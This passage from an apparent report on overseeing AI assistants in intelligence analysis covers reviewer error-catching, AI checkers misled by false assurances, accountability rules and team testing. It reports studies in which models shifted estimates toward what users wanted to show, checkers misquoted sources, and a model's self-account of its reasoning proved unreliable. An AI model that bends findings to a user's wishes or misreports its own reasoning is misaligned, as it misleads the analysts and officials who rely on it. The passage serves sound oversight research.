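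AI reviewers also miss some of the same errors and some different ones. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. He did not count false alarms, so the combined list of reported errors may have been much longer than the best system's list.

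### Why reviewers miss rare errors

The 60 percent catch rate in the example would probably fall if the assistant improved, because errors would be rarer. People searching for something, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Research on vigilance, which goes back to radar operators in the Second World War, has also found that people detect fewer signals the longer they watch.

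When an assistant rarely makes errors, a reviewer becomes less likely to flag them, partly out of boredom and partly because she learns to expect none. Suppose a report of 1,000 statements contains only two errors. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound statements will find about one error and raise about 50 false alarms. After a few such reports, she will want stronger evidence before she flags anything.

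In signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, wrong statements look more suspicious than sound ones on average, but some sound statements look more suspicious than some wrong ones. The reviewer flags everything above some level of suspicion. If she raises that level, she flags fewer sound statements but also misses more wrong ones. If she raises it until she flags only 1 percent of sound statements, and gets no better at telling the two apart, the share of wrong statements she catches falls from 60 to about 33 percent.

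Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, observed a related effect in an AI reviewer that checked short briefs containing nine figures from company filings. Lijo told the reviewer how often the drafting model made mistakes. When he gave the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When he understated the rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5 percent of briefs. Because an AI reviewer doesn't get bored, the experiment isolates the effect of expecting few errors, but it can't show how strong that effect is in people.

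Managers can counter both causes by keeping review sessions short and by planting a few known errors in drafts, so that reviewers regularly find something. Airport security does this by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners see. Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before the report goes out.

### Commit-first and other forcing steps

A forcing step makes people think before they can accept an assistant's work. The best known is the commit-first procedure, in which people give their own answer first. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) reviews past research and reports that this procedure reduced over-reliance in earlier experiments, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, people answered first, and some still switched from right answers to wrong ones.

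Before reading the assistant's draft, an analyst could spend ten minutes writing down her own judgment (for example, how likely she thinks a missile test is), which evidence matters most, and which facts any good report on the subject should contain. The list of facts would later help her notice omissions, which are hard to spot from the draft alone.

Other forcing steps come after people have seen the draft. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on 214 online participants, who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft. After a first look, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and a second had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed.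 A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked to continue. Everyone then wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it mentioned the planted errors.

People who looked for assumptions overlooked errors least often, and those who did the what-if exercise did so most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the people who just clicked. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions exercise reduced over-reliance most, but these comparisons don't support so strong a conclusion.

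A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, gave the opposite result: people who looked for assumptions had less than half the clicking group's odds of giving accurate feedback. However, this analysis exactly reverses the original order of all four groups, and it makes the tasks with planted errors look easier when they had originally looked harder. Right and wrong feedback may have been coded backwards in the adjusted analysis, which would then favour the assumptions exercise. Until someone settles this, the experiment gives managers little reason to adopt or reject either exercise.

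Twelve other people did the exercises while thinking aloud. They often went back to the source material to answer the questions, even when they had barely looked at it before. Sending people back to the source may be the most useful thing a forcing step can do, though the interviews don't show whether it helped anyone find more errors.

### Returning to the sources

A reviewer checks a claim against its source by opening the document, finding the passage and comparing names, dates, numbers and any "not" or "unless". She should also read the sentences on either side, because an accurate quotation can mislead out of context. An evidence-only display speeds this up by showing the passages on screen.

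An analyst can't check every statement in a report of 1,000, so she should check all those that support the key judgement and a random sample of the rest. A small sample gives a poor estimate of the error rate in a fairly accurate report. If 20 of the 1,000 statements are wrong, a random sample of 50 will contain one error on average, and more than a third of such samples will contain none.

Checking a cited source doesn't help if the source is false. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to write fake reports about hackers and software flaws. Ten security professionals, with 15 years' experience on average, each judged 28 genuine texts and 28 fakes.

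| | Judged true | Judged fake |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine texts | 206 | 74 |
| Fake texts | 220 | 60 |

The professionals accepted 79 percent of the fakes and 74 percent of the genuine texts. They were right 47.5 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The paper gives an accuracy of 36.8 percent, which doesn't match its counts. GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, so fakes from current models would probably be more convincing.

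However, Ranade and colleagues did not let the participants look anything up, which analysts would normally do. One fake described the hacking group APT41 as Russian when it is Chinese, an error that a quick search would have corrected. The experiment shows that experts can't rely on how a report reads, but it didn't measure how often they would be fooled after checking an independent source.

There is very little evidence on how well human review works in open-source intelligence. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) covers 74 studies, 48 of them coded in detail. More than twenty studies named invented content as a concern, but only one measured how often it appeared in an open-source intelligence system's output. The rate was 4 percent, under favourable conditions and with a private collection of documents.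 None of the papers on agents tested whether human oversight worked.

That last finding is less striking than it sounds, because the survey includes only four agentic systems. Palmieri and colleagues also chose the studies by hand, and 14 of the 74 were about unrelated subjects such as surgery. They recommend leaving verification to analysts while AI helps with collection and triage. This may be the most sensible arrangement, but it relies on human checking, which these studies of agents did not test.

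### Asking the same question under opposite pressure

An assistant can get every source right and still lean towards the answer its user seems to want. Allen and Peterson (2026) tested this in *Intelligence Without Integrity* by creating price data for 50 imaginary hospitals, some of which had merged. They built in price rises in three of six departments, so they knew the right answer. They gave the data to 14 models in separate sessions, with three versions of the request. The neutral version was to determine the effect of mergers on prices. The others began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices post merger" or "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices post merger".

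The models that were most accurate with the neutral request often changed their answers most under pressure. When the user wanted to show no effect, the estimates from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all fell sharply. The same general pattern appeared when Allen and Peterson relabelled the hospitals as shops. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested and may behave differently.

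One objection is that a user who writes "I want to show" is asking the assistant to argue a case, and a good assistant does what its user asks. Allen and Peterson reply that an assistant can present a finding sympathetically without changing the estimate. This is persuasive, at least for intelligence work, because an analyst who types "find me the evidence for a test" may not realise that she has asked for advocacy, and the minister who reads the result won't know that she did.

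They suggest asking the same question under neutral, supportive and opposing wordings, but they did not test whether this improves conclusions. For the missile question, the analyst could open three new sessions, give each the same documents and ask each for a probability, using a different wording in each. Answers of 65, 70 and 75 percent would mean the wording made little difference, while 30, 60 and 85 percent would mean it is influencing the answer. Averaging the three would not fix that, so she should go back to the evidence and check which items each session emphasised or ignored.

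Stable answers can still be wrong. A model can make the same mistake however the request is worded, and a planted exercise schedule would mislead all three sessions. Some variation is also normal when a model answers the same question more than once, so she should repeat the neutral request a few times before concluding that the pressure changed the answer.

### Using a second AI as a checker

AI checkers are cheap enough to review every statement, but their quality varies widely. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested them on scientific papers with planted errors. The strongest caught between 57 and 73 percent of the subtlest errors. Two open-weight reviewers specialised in machine learning caught under 3 percent of all errors, even in machine-learning papers.

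A good checker may still trust information it should examine. Liu and Gao asked AI models to look for security flaws in flawed and repaired versions of the same pieces of software. The models also received notes from an analysis tool, some of which the researchers had falsified. The falsified notes were either false assurances that a missing safety check was present in the flawed version or false alarms that the repaired version still lacked one. The results for one model, deepseek-chat, were as follows.

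| False note | Accuracy with true notes | Accuracy with the false note | Answers that disputed the false note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance that a check is present | 75% | 64% | 28% |
| Alarm that a check is missing | 67% | 79% | 80% |

False alarms improved accuracy because they prompted the model to look for the supposedly missing check, which it usually found, whereas false assurances discouraged it from looking further. The model could usually spot false assurances, rejecting 76 percent of them when asked to check each claim separately. In a follow-up with seven other models, false assurances significantly reduced four models' detection of flaws, by 13 to 19 percentage points.

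Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. Presenting the tool's assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of software but by only 7 points on new software, which could be due to chance. Printing the relevant line of code beside each claim made no difference, even when the line contradicted the claim.

A separate checking step worked better. The model tested every note against the code in one request, then received the results in a second request and gave a verdict. On new software whose notes contained false assurances, accuracy rose from 54 to 66 percent, and it did not fall when the notes were true. A second model's accuracy rose from 78 to 84 percent, which could be chance.

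In an intelligence draft, the riskiest sentence to pass to a checker may be an assurance such as "all dates verified against the original notices". Whoever sets up the checker should remove such assurances, give it the claims and the documents, and have it test each claim separately. Using a different model from the one that wrote the draft would also help, though models from different companies share many errors.

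AI checkers are particularly bad at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues made pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one error and had AI checkers score them. When the error was something added or altered, the checkers gave the flawed note the lower score 79 to 94 percent of the time. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50 to 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Fox and colleagues think this is because a missing fact leaves no text for the checker to examine.

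The checkers did better when they listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the two versions of this method flagged only 25 and 37 percent of the notes with omissions, and wrongly flagged 3 and 6 percent of the complete ones. The gap between catching factual errors and catching omissions may be smaller for doctors, since a separate study cited by Fox and colleagues found that they caught both about equally often. A manager with little time for review could therefore leave most of the claim-by-claim checking to software and ask people to look for what is missing.

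People can also use disagreement between AI checkers to decide which claims to review. In the cardiology study, experts found errors in 27.3 percent of the accepted claims that a second AI disputed, compared with 2.2 percent of the other accepted claims. The sample was small, and the percentages imply about three errors in 11 disputed claims and two in 89 undisputed ones. Those two errors are a reason to check some undisputed claims as well.

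*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) reports a simulation of AI error checking in the US food-aid programme. When the AI flagged only 60 percent of the errors it was able to detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target for payment errors if reviewers looked only at flagged cases, and 25 met it if ordinary review continued as well. When the AI flagged all the errors it was able to detect, these figures rose only to 21 and 27, because there were some kinds of error it could not detect.

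Checkers also make mistakes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists who examined AI reviews of published papers found a few cases in which the AI misquoted a paper and then criticised the paper for the misquoted text. An analyst should check the source before accepting a checker's correction.

### When checking uses up the time saved

Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same model to draft a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One compares the draft with the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes, leaving both errors in. A manager who measures only time would reward the second analyst.

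Lijo proposes measuring errors in the finished work as well, and calculating a break-even cost:

minutes saved per task ÷ extra errors per task.

If an assistant saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors in every 100 tasks, it saves ten hours for each extra error (18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes). It is worth using only if an average error takes up less time than that later.

Review time also limits how much an assistant can speed up the work. OpenAI announced that leading models could do the professional tasks in its GDPval benchmark roughly 100 times faster than experts. When the time experts needed to review the output and redo the failures was included, the speedup for GPT-5 was between 1.12 and 1.39 times, according to figures Lijo cites from the benchmark's paper. He calculates that reviewing every output would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times even if GPT-5 had made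 no mistakes. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they can't exceed that limit unless review gets faster or people check less.

It can make sense to stop checking if errors are rare and cheap enough. In Lijo's simplified model, a draft contains at most one important error, which takes *κ* minutes to find on average. Fixing it takes *R* minutes if the reviewer catches it, and it causes *c* minutes of work if she doesn't. Checking is worthwhile only when the share of drafts with an error is above

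*κ* / (*c* − *R*).

If checking a draft takes five minutes, fixing an error takes ten and dealing with a missed error later takes 600, review saves time when more than about 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error. To be 95 percent confident that an assistant's error rate is below that, an agency would have to check 352 comparable drafts and find no errors. If a missed error takes 1,000 hours to deal with, as it easily could when a minister acts on it, the agency would need about 36,000 error-free drafts. Intelligence services are unlikely to have that many comparable reports, so they can't justify skipping review on the assistant's record alone.

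Analysts can decide how much review each statement deserves. If one reviewer flags 61 statements in a 1,000-statement report and each flag takes five minutes to follow up, the follow-up will take about five hours. A second independent reviewer would add about 51 flags, five of them real errors, so each extra error found would take nearly an hour of follow-up, in addition to the reviewer's reading time. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend on a statement that supports the key judgement, but probably not on a detail about the history of the test range. The second reviewer should therefore concentrate on the statements that could change the conclusion.

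## Deciding who answers for the judgement

Some errors will get past every reviewer, so whoever sets up the team also has to decide who answers for them. Agencies usually promise that a person remains responsible. That can mean that she did the work, could have prevented the error, has to explain it, or will bear the penalty. When an analyst works alone, all four usually apply to her. When she uses an assistant, they no longer all apply to the same person, because software does part of the work, and the people who chose, updated and sold it don't sign the report.

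### One error, five people

Suppose the missile report rated a test as likely, at about 75 percent, and the neighbour held only an exercise. The report isn't wrong for that reason alone, since a quarter of events rated at 75 percent should fail to happen. But an inquiry then finds that the sea closure notice behind the key judgement was two years old. The assistant had dated it from a website's repost.

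The provider had introduced this fault in an update three weeks earlier. The official who bought the tool had skipped the usual rerun of test cases with known answers. The manager had halved the review time when the assistant was introduced. The reviewer read the draft without opening the notice, and the analyst relied on the assistant's summary.

| Person | Did the work? | Could have prevented the error? | Must explain it? | Likely penalty |
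|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Chose the evidence and edited the draft | Yes, by opening the notice | Yes, to her supervisor and perhaps the minister | The heaviest, since she signed |
| Reviewer | Read the draft | Yes, with enough time | To the manager | A reprimand |
| Manager | No | Yes, by leaving time for source checks | Only if the inquiry asks about workload | Usually none |
| Tool buyer | No | Yes, by testing the update | Only if the inquiry asks about the tool | Usually none |
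| Provider | Built the software that misdated the notice | Yes, by testing or announcing the change | If the contract requires it | A lost contract at most |

All five could have prevented the error. The analyst is likely to be penalised more than the buyer, even though the buyer's test would have protected every analyst in the agency and her check would have protected only one report. Blaming the buyer doesn't excuse the analyst, who didn't open the document her judgement depended on. She can explain why she trusted the notice, but somebody else has to explain why the software misdated it and why nobody noticed for three weeks.

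### American rules

US intelligence rules are clearest about the responsibilities of analysts and agency heads. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Directive 203, does not mention AI. It requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, distinguish information from assumptions and judgements, assess plausible alternatives, and explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones. They must not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong. Agency heads must ensure that products meet these standards, and an ombuds office hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure.

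Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a citation wherever a judgement, an alternative or a confidence level depends on a source. The citation should be to the most original source fit to use. An analyst who has read only an assistant's summary of a notice should therefore cite the notice itself, which gives her a reason to read it.

The same directive requires agencies to keep, for at least a year, a record of cited sources that might otherwise disappear, such as a chat transcript. The rule dates from 2015 and was presumably written for chats between people. It applies only to sources that a product cites, so agencies wouldn't have to keep a conversation in which an assistant suggested the hypotheses but supplied no evidence. A year may also be too short, because it often takes a long time to find out whether a judgement was right.

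In December 2024, ODNI extended the citation rules to cover services that use AI, as Federal News Network reported. Pangea Research describes the new standard as the first to set citation requirements for machine learning, computer vision and generative AI.

Under Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), staff remain "responsible and accountable" for analysis, decisions and outcomes that draw on AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject its findings. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy or operations prevent it. They must also audit their systems, test for unexpected changes in performance, and have a process for identifying who is accountable for inaccurate outputs. In the missile case, an inquiry based on these duties would examine the skipped test as well as the unopened notice. However,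 most of the directive does not apply to free public tools that an agency uses on the same terms as everyone else.

In June 2026 it became less certain how much of Directive 505 still applies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded a 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", and ordered agencies to update their AI policies. The directive takes its minimum risk practices from the 2024 memorandum and its companion framework. Its clause on staff responsibility does not depend on either, and the Federation of American Scientists still listed the directive in July. An agency should confirm which parts still bind it before it bases sign-off rules on them.

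The new memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and for protecting civil liberties. It does not assign responsibility for a mistaken assessment. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, approves of the general approach, arguing that it places accountability where authority already lies. He also points out that agencies depend on AI infrastructure they do not own. The memorandum addresses this with the principle that no company should be able to change a system materially without the government's knowledge and approval. If the provider's contract included that requirement, the unannounced update to the missile assistant would be a breach, provided the change counted as material.

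### Collective ownership in Britain

The Joint Intelligence Committee is collectively responsible for Britain's most senior intelligence assessments. Its members, the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials from other departments, agree the assessments before they go to ministers. This protects a junior drafter from carrying the blame alone, but it can also mean that nobody is penalised. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence on Iraq's weapons found serious faults, but he said no single individual was to blame.

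*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, examines how AI fits into this system. Megan Hughes and her co-authors concluded that the organisation producing an assessment is ultimately responsible for evaluating the accuracy and error rates of its AI methods. Analysts have to take the known limitations into account when they reach their conclusions. This division is sensible because an analyst can check a single notice but can't measure how often the software misdates them.

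### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes a useful contrast, although it excludes systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

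The American directive also gives staff the right to reject an AI's findings, but the EU puts more of the burden on the provider and the buyer. Even so, making people aware of automation bias is a weak remedy, since general warnings have had mixed results in experiments.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The original date was 2 August 2026, and the delay covers systems for law enforcement and credit assessment, as the National Law Review explains. The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to a timeline in *AI Act* (2025), from the European Parliament's research service. Article 14 could eventually cover a police analyst whose software evaluates the reliability of evidence, but it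 would not cover an analyst doing similar work for an intelligence service.

### Two objections to relying on the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people often blame the nearest operator for the failure of a system that the operator barely controlled. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her cases, the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it.

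One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that the system had sent a valve the signal to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open and the reactor was losing coolant. They received much of the blame. An assistant that marks a notice "date verified" could mislead an analyst in the same way if the mark means only that the software found a date on the page.

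Elish's case histories show how blame can shift, but not how often it does. The comparison also fits some analysts better than others. The operators at Three Mile Island had to act quickly amid confusing alarms. An analyst with two days and a link to the notice has control over whether she opens it, so it is fair to ask why if she doesn't. A security analyst with two minutes for each alert is in a position much closer to that of those operators.

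In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argues that people generally cannot do the oversight these policies expect. Requiring it can make things worse, because an agency can defend a poor tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Green proposes that agencies justify using the tool at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the tool.

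Experiments on analysts' work give Green some support. In Microsoft's phishing trial, professionals who could reject the agent's verdict still missed almost half of the attacks it had wrongly cleared. Green's remedy is harder to apply to intelligence, because an agency can't publish a test that reveals which missile sites its software fails to recognise. A legislative committee or an inspector general with access to secret results could provide some of the scrutiny that publication would. Even when the results stay secret, it makes sense to demand that an agency relying on human checking has measured how many errors its people catch with the tool.

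### What a signature can do

The first reason for having a named signatory is that the minister needs someone to question. An assistant can produce reasons on request, but nobody can hold it to them. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) therefore proposes amending Directive 203 to require analysts who use generative AI to rely on "their own, independent judgment" and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. McMahon, a senior US intelligence analyst, would apply this to assessments and judgements but not to all the data that software may have processed beforehand. He concedes that it may become hard to separate what the tool suggested from what the analyst thinks.

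Signing may also make people check more carefully. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied how accountability affected students doing a simulated flight task. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors, but holding students to account for other things did not have this effect. In an earlier simulator study of airline pilots, Mosier and her colleagues found that imposing accountability from outside made no significant difference, but pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. An agency would probably do better to ask an analyst how she reached her judgement than to remind her that she signed it.

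The threat of a penalty is weak when errors rarely come to light. Suppose 2 percent of unchecked drafts contain a serious error, and later events expose one error in ten. An analyst who never checks will be caught on one draft in 500. If the agency also compares a random fifth of its reports with their sources, and these audits find every serious error, 28 percent of errors come to light and she is caught on about one draft in 180. Auditing more reports therefore strengthens the incentive to check without a harsher penalty. Harsh penalties might lead analysts to make vague judgements or hide mistakes that colleagues need to know about.

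Requiring sign-off gives the signatory an incentive to get the judgement right, but the incentive works only if they have enough authority, time, information and skill to act on it.

Authority means that she can delay the report, strike out the assistant's text or refuse to sign, without permission from whoever promoted the tool. A manager can look up how often anyone has done any of these. If nobody has refused in a year, the drafts may have been excellent, or refusing may harm an analyst's career.

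The time she needs depends on how much evidence supports the judgement. If the key judgement depends on 12 statements and each takes five minutes to check, she needs an hour. In twenty minutes she can check four, and if she picks them at random she has a one in three chance of reaching the misdated notice.

She also needs the original documents, the assistant's known weaknesses, the date of its last update, and a list of searches that found nothing. The assistant should keep what a source reported separate from its own interpretation. In McMahon's example, a suspect under surveillance ran traffic lights and drove the wrong way down a one-way street. The summary of the surveillance report should include those facts, not just describe the driving as "evasive", so that the signatory can decide whether the suspect was avoiding surveillance or driving badly.

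Knowledge of the subject is the most important skill. An analyst who can't read the notice's language cannot vouch for its translation, however much she knows about language models. A linguist could sign for the translation, and the tool's owner could sign that the current version passed its tests. One person should still sign for the whole judgement, because otherwise each signatory may assume that another has checked how the parts fit together.

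Some work can't meet these conditions. If software closes thousands of security alerts a day, asking an analyst to approve each one would create the arrangement that Elish and Green criticise. The manager who set the threshold for closing alerts should sign instead, and that signature should cover the number of missed attacks the threshold is expected to allow.

### Records that show how a judgement came about

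A signature on a report shows who accepted it, but investigators also need to know what that person saw and did. Most of that information is lost within weeks unless the software records it at the time.

| Record | What it helps to establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Passages the assistant wrote | Who did the work | An analyst can rewrite every word and still keep the assistant's idea |
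| The analyst's earlier judgement | Whether the assistant changed her mind | She may already have read an AI summary of the evidence |
| Sources she opened | Whether she had a chance to catch the error | Opening a document is not the same as reading it |
| Changes to the draft, with reasons | What she examined and rejected | Tidying the prose can look like scrutiny |
| Dissent, and who overruled it | Who else could have prevented the error | People may keep quiet if their superiors read the record |
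| Model version and latest test results | Whether the tool was fit for the task | The test may not have covered this kind of document |

In the missile case, this record would show that the analyst put the chance of a test at 50 percent before she used the assistant, raised it to 75 percent after reading the assistant's summary, and never opened the notice. It might also show that she asked for another day and the manager refused. Without that entry, investigators would probably see only her careless mistake.

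An article in The Cipher Brief proposes preserving each judgement exactly as the analyst first made it, with its source, the system action that surfaced it and the decisions people made about it. Nobody could then soften an old forecast after learning what happened. The writers, who are building an intelligence team of this kind, do not accept a model's account of its own reasoning as a record of why it reached a conclusion. Agencies should not accept it either. If someone later asks the assistant why it misdated the notice, it may produce a plausible story, but an engineer could use the saved page and the model version to reproduce the error.

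Detailed records take time, but software can log most items automatically. The analyst only has to write reasons for changes that affect a key judgement. The agency should keep the record for as long as the judgement could still turn out to be wrong, which for many estimates is well over a year.

### Telling readers what AI did

Experiments suggest that a simple AI label mostly makes readers suspicious, although the professor at the National Intelligence University who wants analysts to disclose AI-written passages and prompts assumes that disclosure helps readers. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written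 them. The effect was about a third the size of the effect of labelling a headline "false", and arose largely because people assumed that AI had written the whole article without supervision.

Labels may have less effect on how persuasive an argument is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages on public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written the messages and others that a human expert had. They report that the messages changed people's opinions by similar amounts whatever the label.

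Admitting to AI use can also make others trust a person less, as Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) found in 13 experiments for *The Transparency Dilemma*. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use. Analysts who expect this reaction have a reason to disclose as little as they can, so software should record AI use rather than rely on them to report it.

None of these experiments tested ministers, who know the intelligence service and can ask it questions. Still, a general label such as "AI contributed to this report" would be a poor choice. It might lead a minister to discount sound judgements, and he couldn't tell from it which ones depend on software. Once nearly every report carries the label, he will learn nothing from it. Directive 505's duty to disclose "substantial" influence has a similar weakness, because agencies have to decide for themselves what counts as substantial.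 McMahon also points out that AI may have sorted or retrieved the material before it reached the analyst, who therefore can't attest to every use.

A more useful note would describe what the AI did to a particular piece of evidence and what a person did about it, such as "software translated this notice and a linguist checked the date". It would not need to mention routine help with spelling, although that would remain in the record.

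### Passing on the uncertainty

An assistant adds uncertainty that the minister may need to know about. In the CETaS study, decision-makers trusted AI more to identify events than to work out their causes. They were also more willing to rely on an AI-derived finding when non-AI sources supported it. Their technical knowledge varied widely. Hughes and her co-authors recommend a layered approach, in which any reader can understand the main assessment and those who want details of the system's performance can ask for them. They also suggest short, optional expert briefings before important decisions that rely heavily on AI. These findings reflect what participants said they would trust, and they may behave differently in a crisis.

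The doubt about the tool has to enter the judgement before anyone can pass it on. Suppose a missile test has a 75 percent chance if the closure notice is current and a 40 percent chance if it is old, and the assistant dates such notices correctly 90 percent of the time. The overall probability is

0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 40 = 71.5 percent.

The difference is too small to change the wording, since 71.5 and 75 percent both count as "likely" on the American scale. But the minister's decision might change if the notice turned out to be old. The analyst should therefore say in a separate sentence that confidence is moderate because the judgement depends on a notice whose date nobody has confirmed, and that a test is unlikely if the notice is old. Directive 203 already calls for this kind of explanation when a judgement depends on an important assumption.

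An analyst who writes "moderate confidence" would also need to give her reason, because Directive 203 doesn't define confidence levels. The National Intelligence University found that analysts and agencies have used them inconsistently as a result. The assistant's 90 percent can't replace a confidence level, because the analyst's confidence also depends on her other evidence and on how well she understands the neighbour.

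Allied services also need to agree on the words they use for probability. Britain's probability yardstick calls a 40 percent chance a "realistic possibility", while the American scale calls it "unlikely". An assistant that translates or merges reports from both countries should keep the original number whenever a report gives one.

Analysts may fear that the minister will trust them less if they admit doubt. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this on the public in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*. A numerical range lowered trust only slightly, while vaguer verbal statements lowered it more. That is a reason to give the minister the two probabilities, 75 and 40 percent, instead of a general warning that AI can make mistakes. But if a linguist can confirm the date in ten minutes, the analyst should have it confirmed and leave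 the caveat out.

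## Testing the team and watching for lost skill

Even an agency that chooses its displays, reviews and sign-off rules carefully may not know whether its analysts judge better with the assistant than without it. A buyer or supervisor can find out by testing the analysts alone, the assistant alone and the two together on the same cases with known answers. Repeating parts of the test later can also show whether analysts are losing the skill they need to check the assistant.

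### A three-way test with 200 cases

Suppose a supervisor collects 200 past episodes at missile ranges and asks whether a test followed each one within two weeks. The assistant answers for every episode without seeing the analysts' judgements. For each episode, an analyst then records her own judgement, reads the assistant's answer and records a final judgement. The assistant's answers and the analysts' first judgements compare as follows.

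| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Analyst right** | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| **Analyst wrong** | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| **Total** | 160 | 40 | 200 |

This example assumes that analysts keep their answer whenever the assistant agrees with it. They disagree with the assistant on 60 cases. They accept its correction in 24 of the 40 cases where it is right, and keep their own answer in 14 of the 20 where it is wrong. The team gets 120 + 24 + 14 = 158 cases right, which is 18 more than the analysts would get alone but two fewer than the assistant would get alone.

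Two rates describe how the analysts handled the disagreements:

relative AI reliance = right corrections accepted ÷ right corrections offered = 24 / 40 = 60 percent

relative self-reliance = wrong corrections rejected ÷ wrong corrections offered = 14 / 20 = 70 percent

The supervisor could not calculate either rate without the first judgement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from a case where the person and the AI already agreed. The first judgement also lets the supervisor compare the team with the best possible use of both sets of answers. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes this benchmark, which is 180 here.

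Buyers should ask vendors for the counts behind any reliance figure, because researchers label the same behaviour differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares three systems of labels. Switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is called "correct AI reliance" in one system and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

### What would raise the score

| Change | Team's score |
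|---|---|
| None | 158 |
| Accept 70 percent of right corrections instead of 60 | 162 |
| Reject 80 percent of wrong corrections instead of 70 | 160 |
| Accept every right correction | 174 |
| Reject every wrong correction | 164 |
| Always follow the assistant | 160 |

Accepting more right corrections helps most, because the assistant offers twice as many right corrections as wrong ones. But if a supervisor just tells analysts to trust the assistant more, they will also accept more wrong corrections. In the signal detection model used earlier for reviewers, analysts who get no better at telling good advice from bad can reach only about 162, however willing they are to accept advice. To exceed that, they need better evidence on the screen or practice with feedback.

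The average of 79 percent does not show which problem a team has. Analysts who accepted 30 of the 40 right corrections and rejected only 8 of the 20 wrong ones would also score 158, but they would need to become more sceptical. The average can also combine an analyst who accepts every correction with one who accepts none. It also counts all errors equally, even if the six wrong corrections that analysts accepted all led them to dismiss a real test.

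Two hundred cases are enough to support some conclusions but not others. The advice corrected 24 of the analysts' answers and spoiled 6, and chance would produce a split that uneven only about once in 700 tests. The two-case gap between the team and the assistant could easily be chance, since the team did worse on 16 cases and better on 14. The self-reliance rate is also very uncertain because it is based on only 20 cases, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 85 percent. A supervisor who cares most about how analysts handle wrong advice should add cases on which the assistant fails, then weight the results to match its normal error rate.

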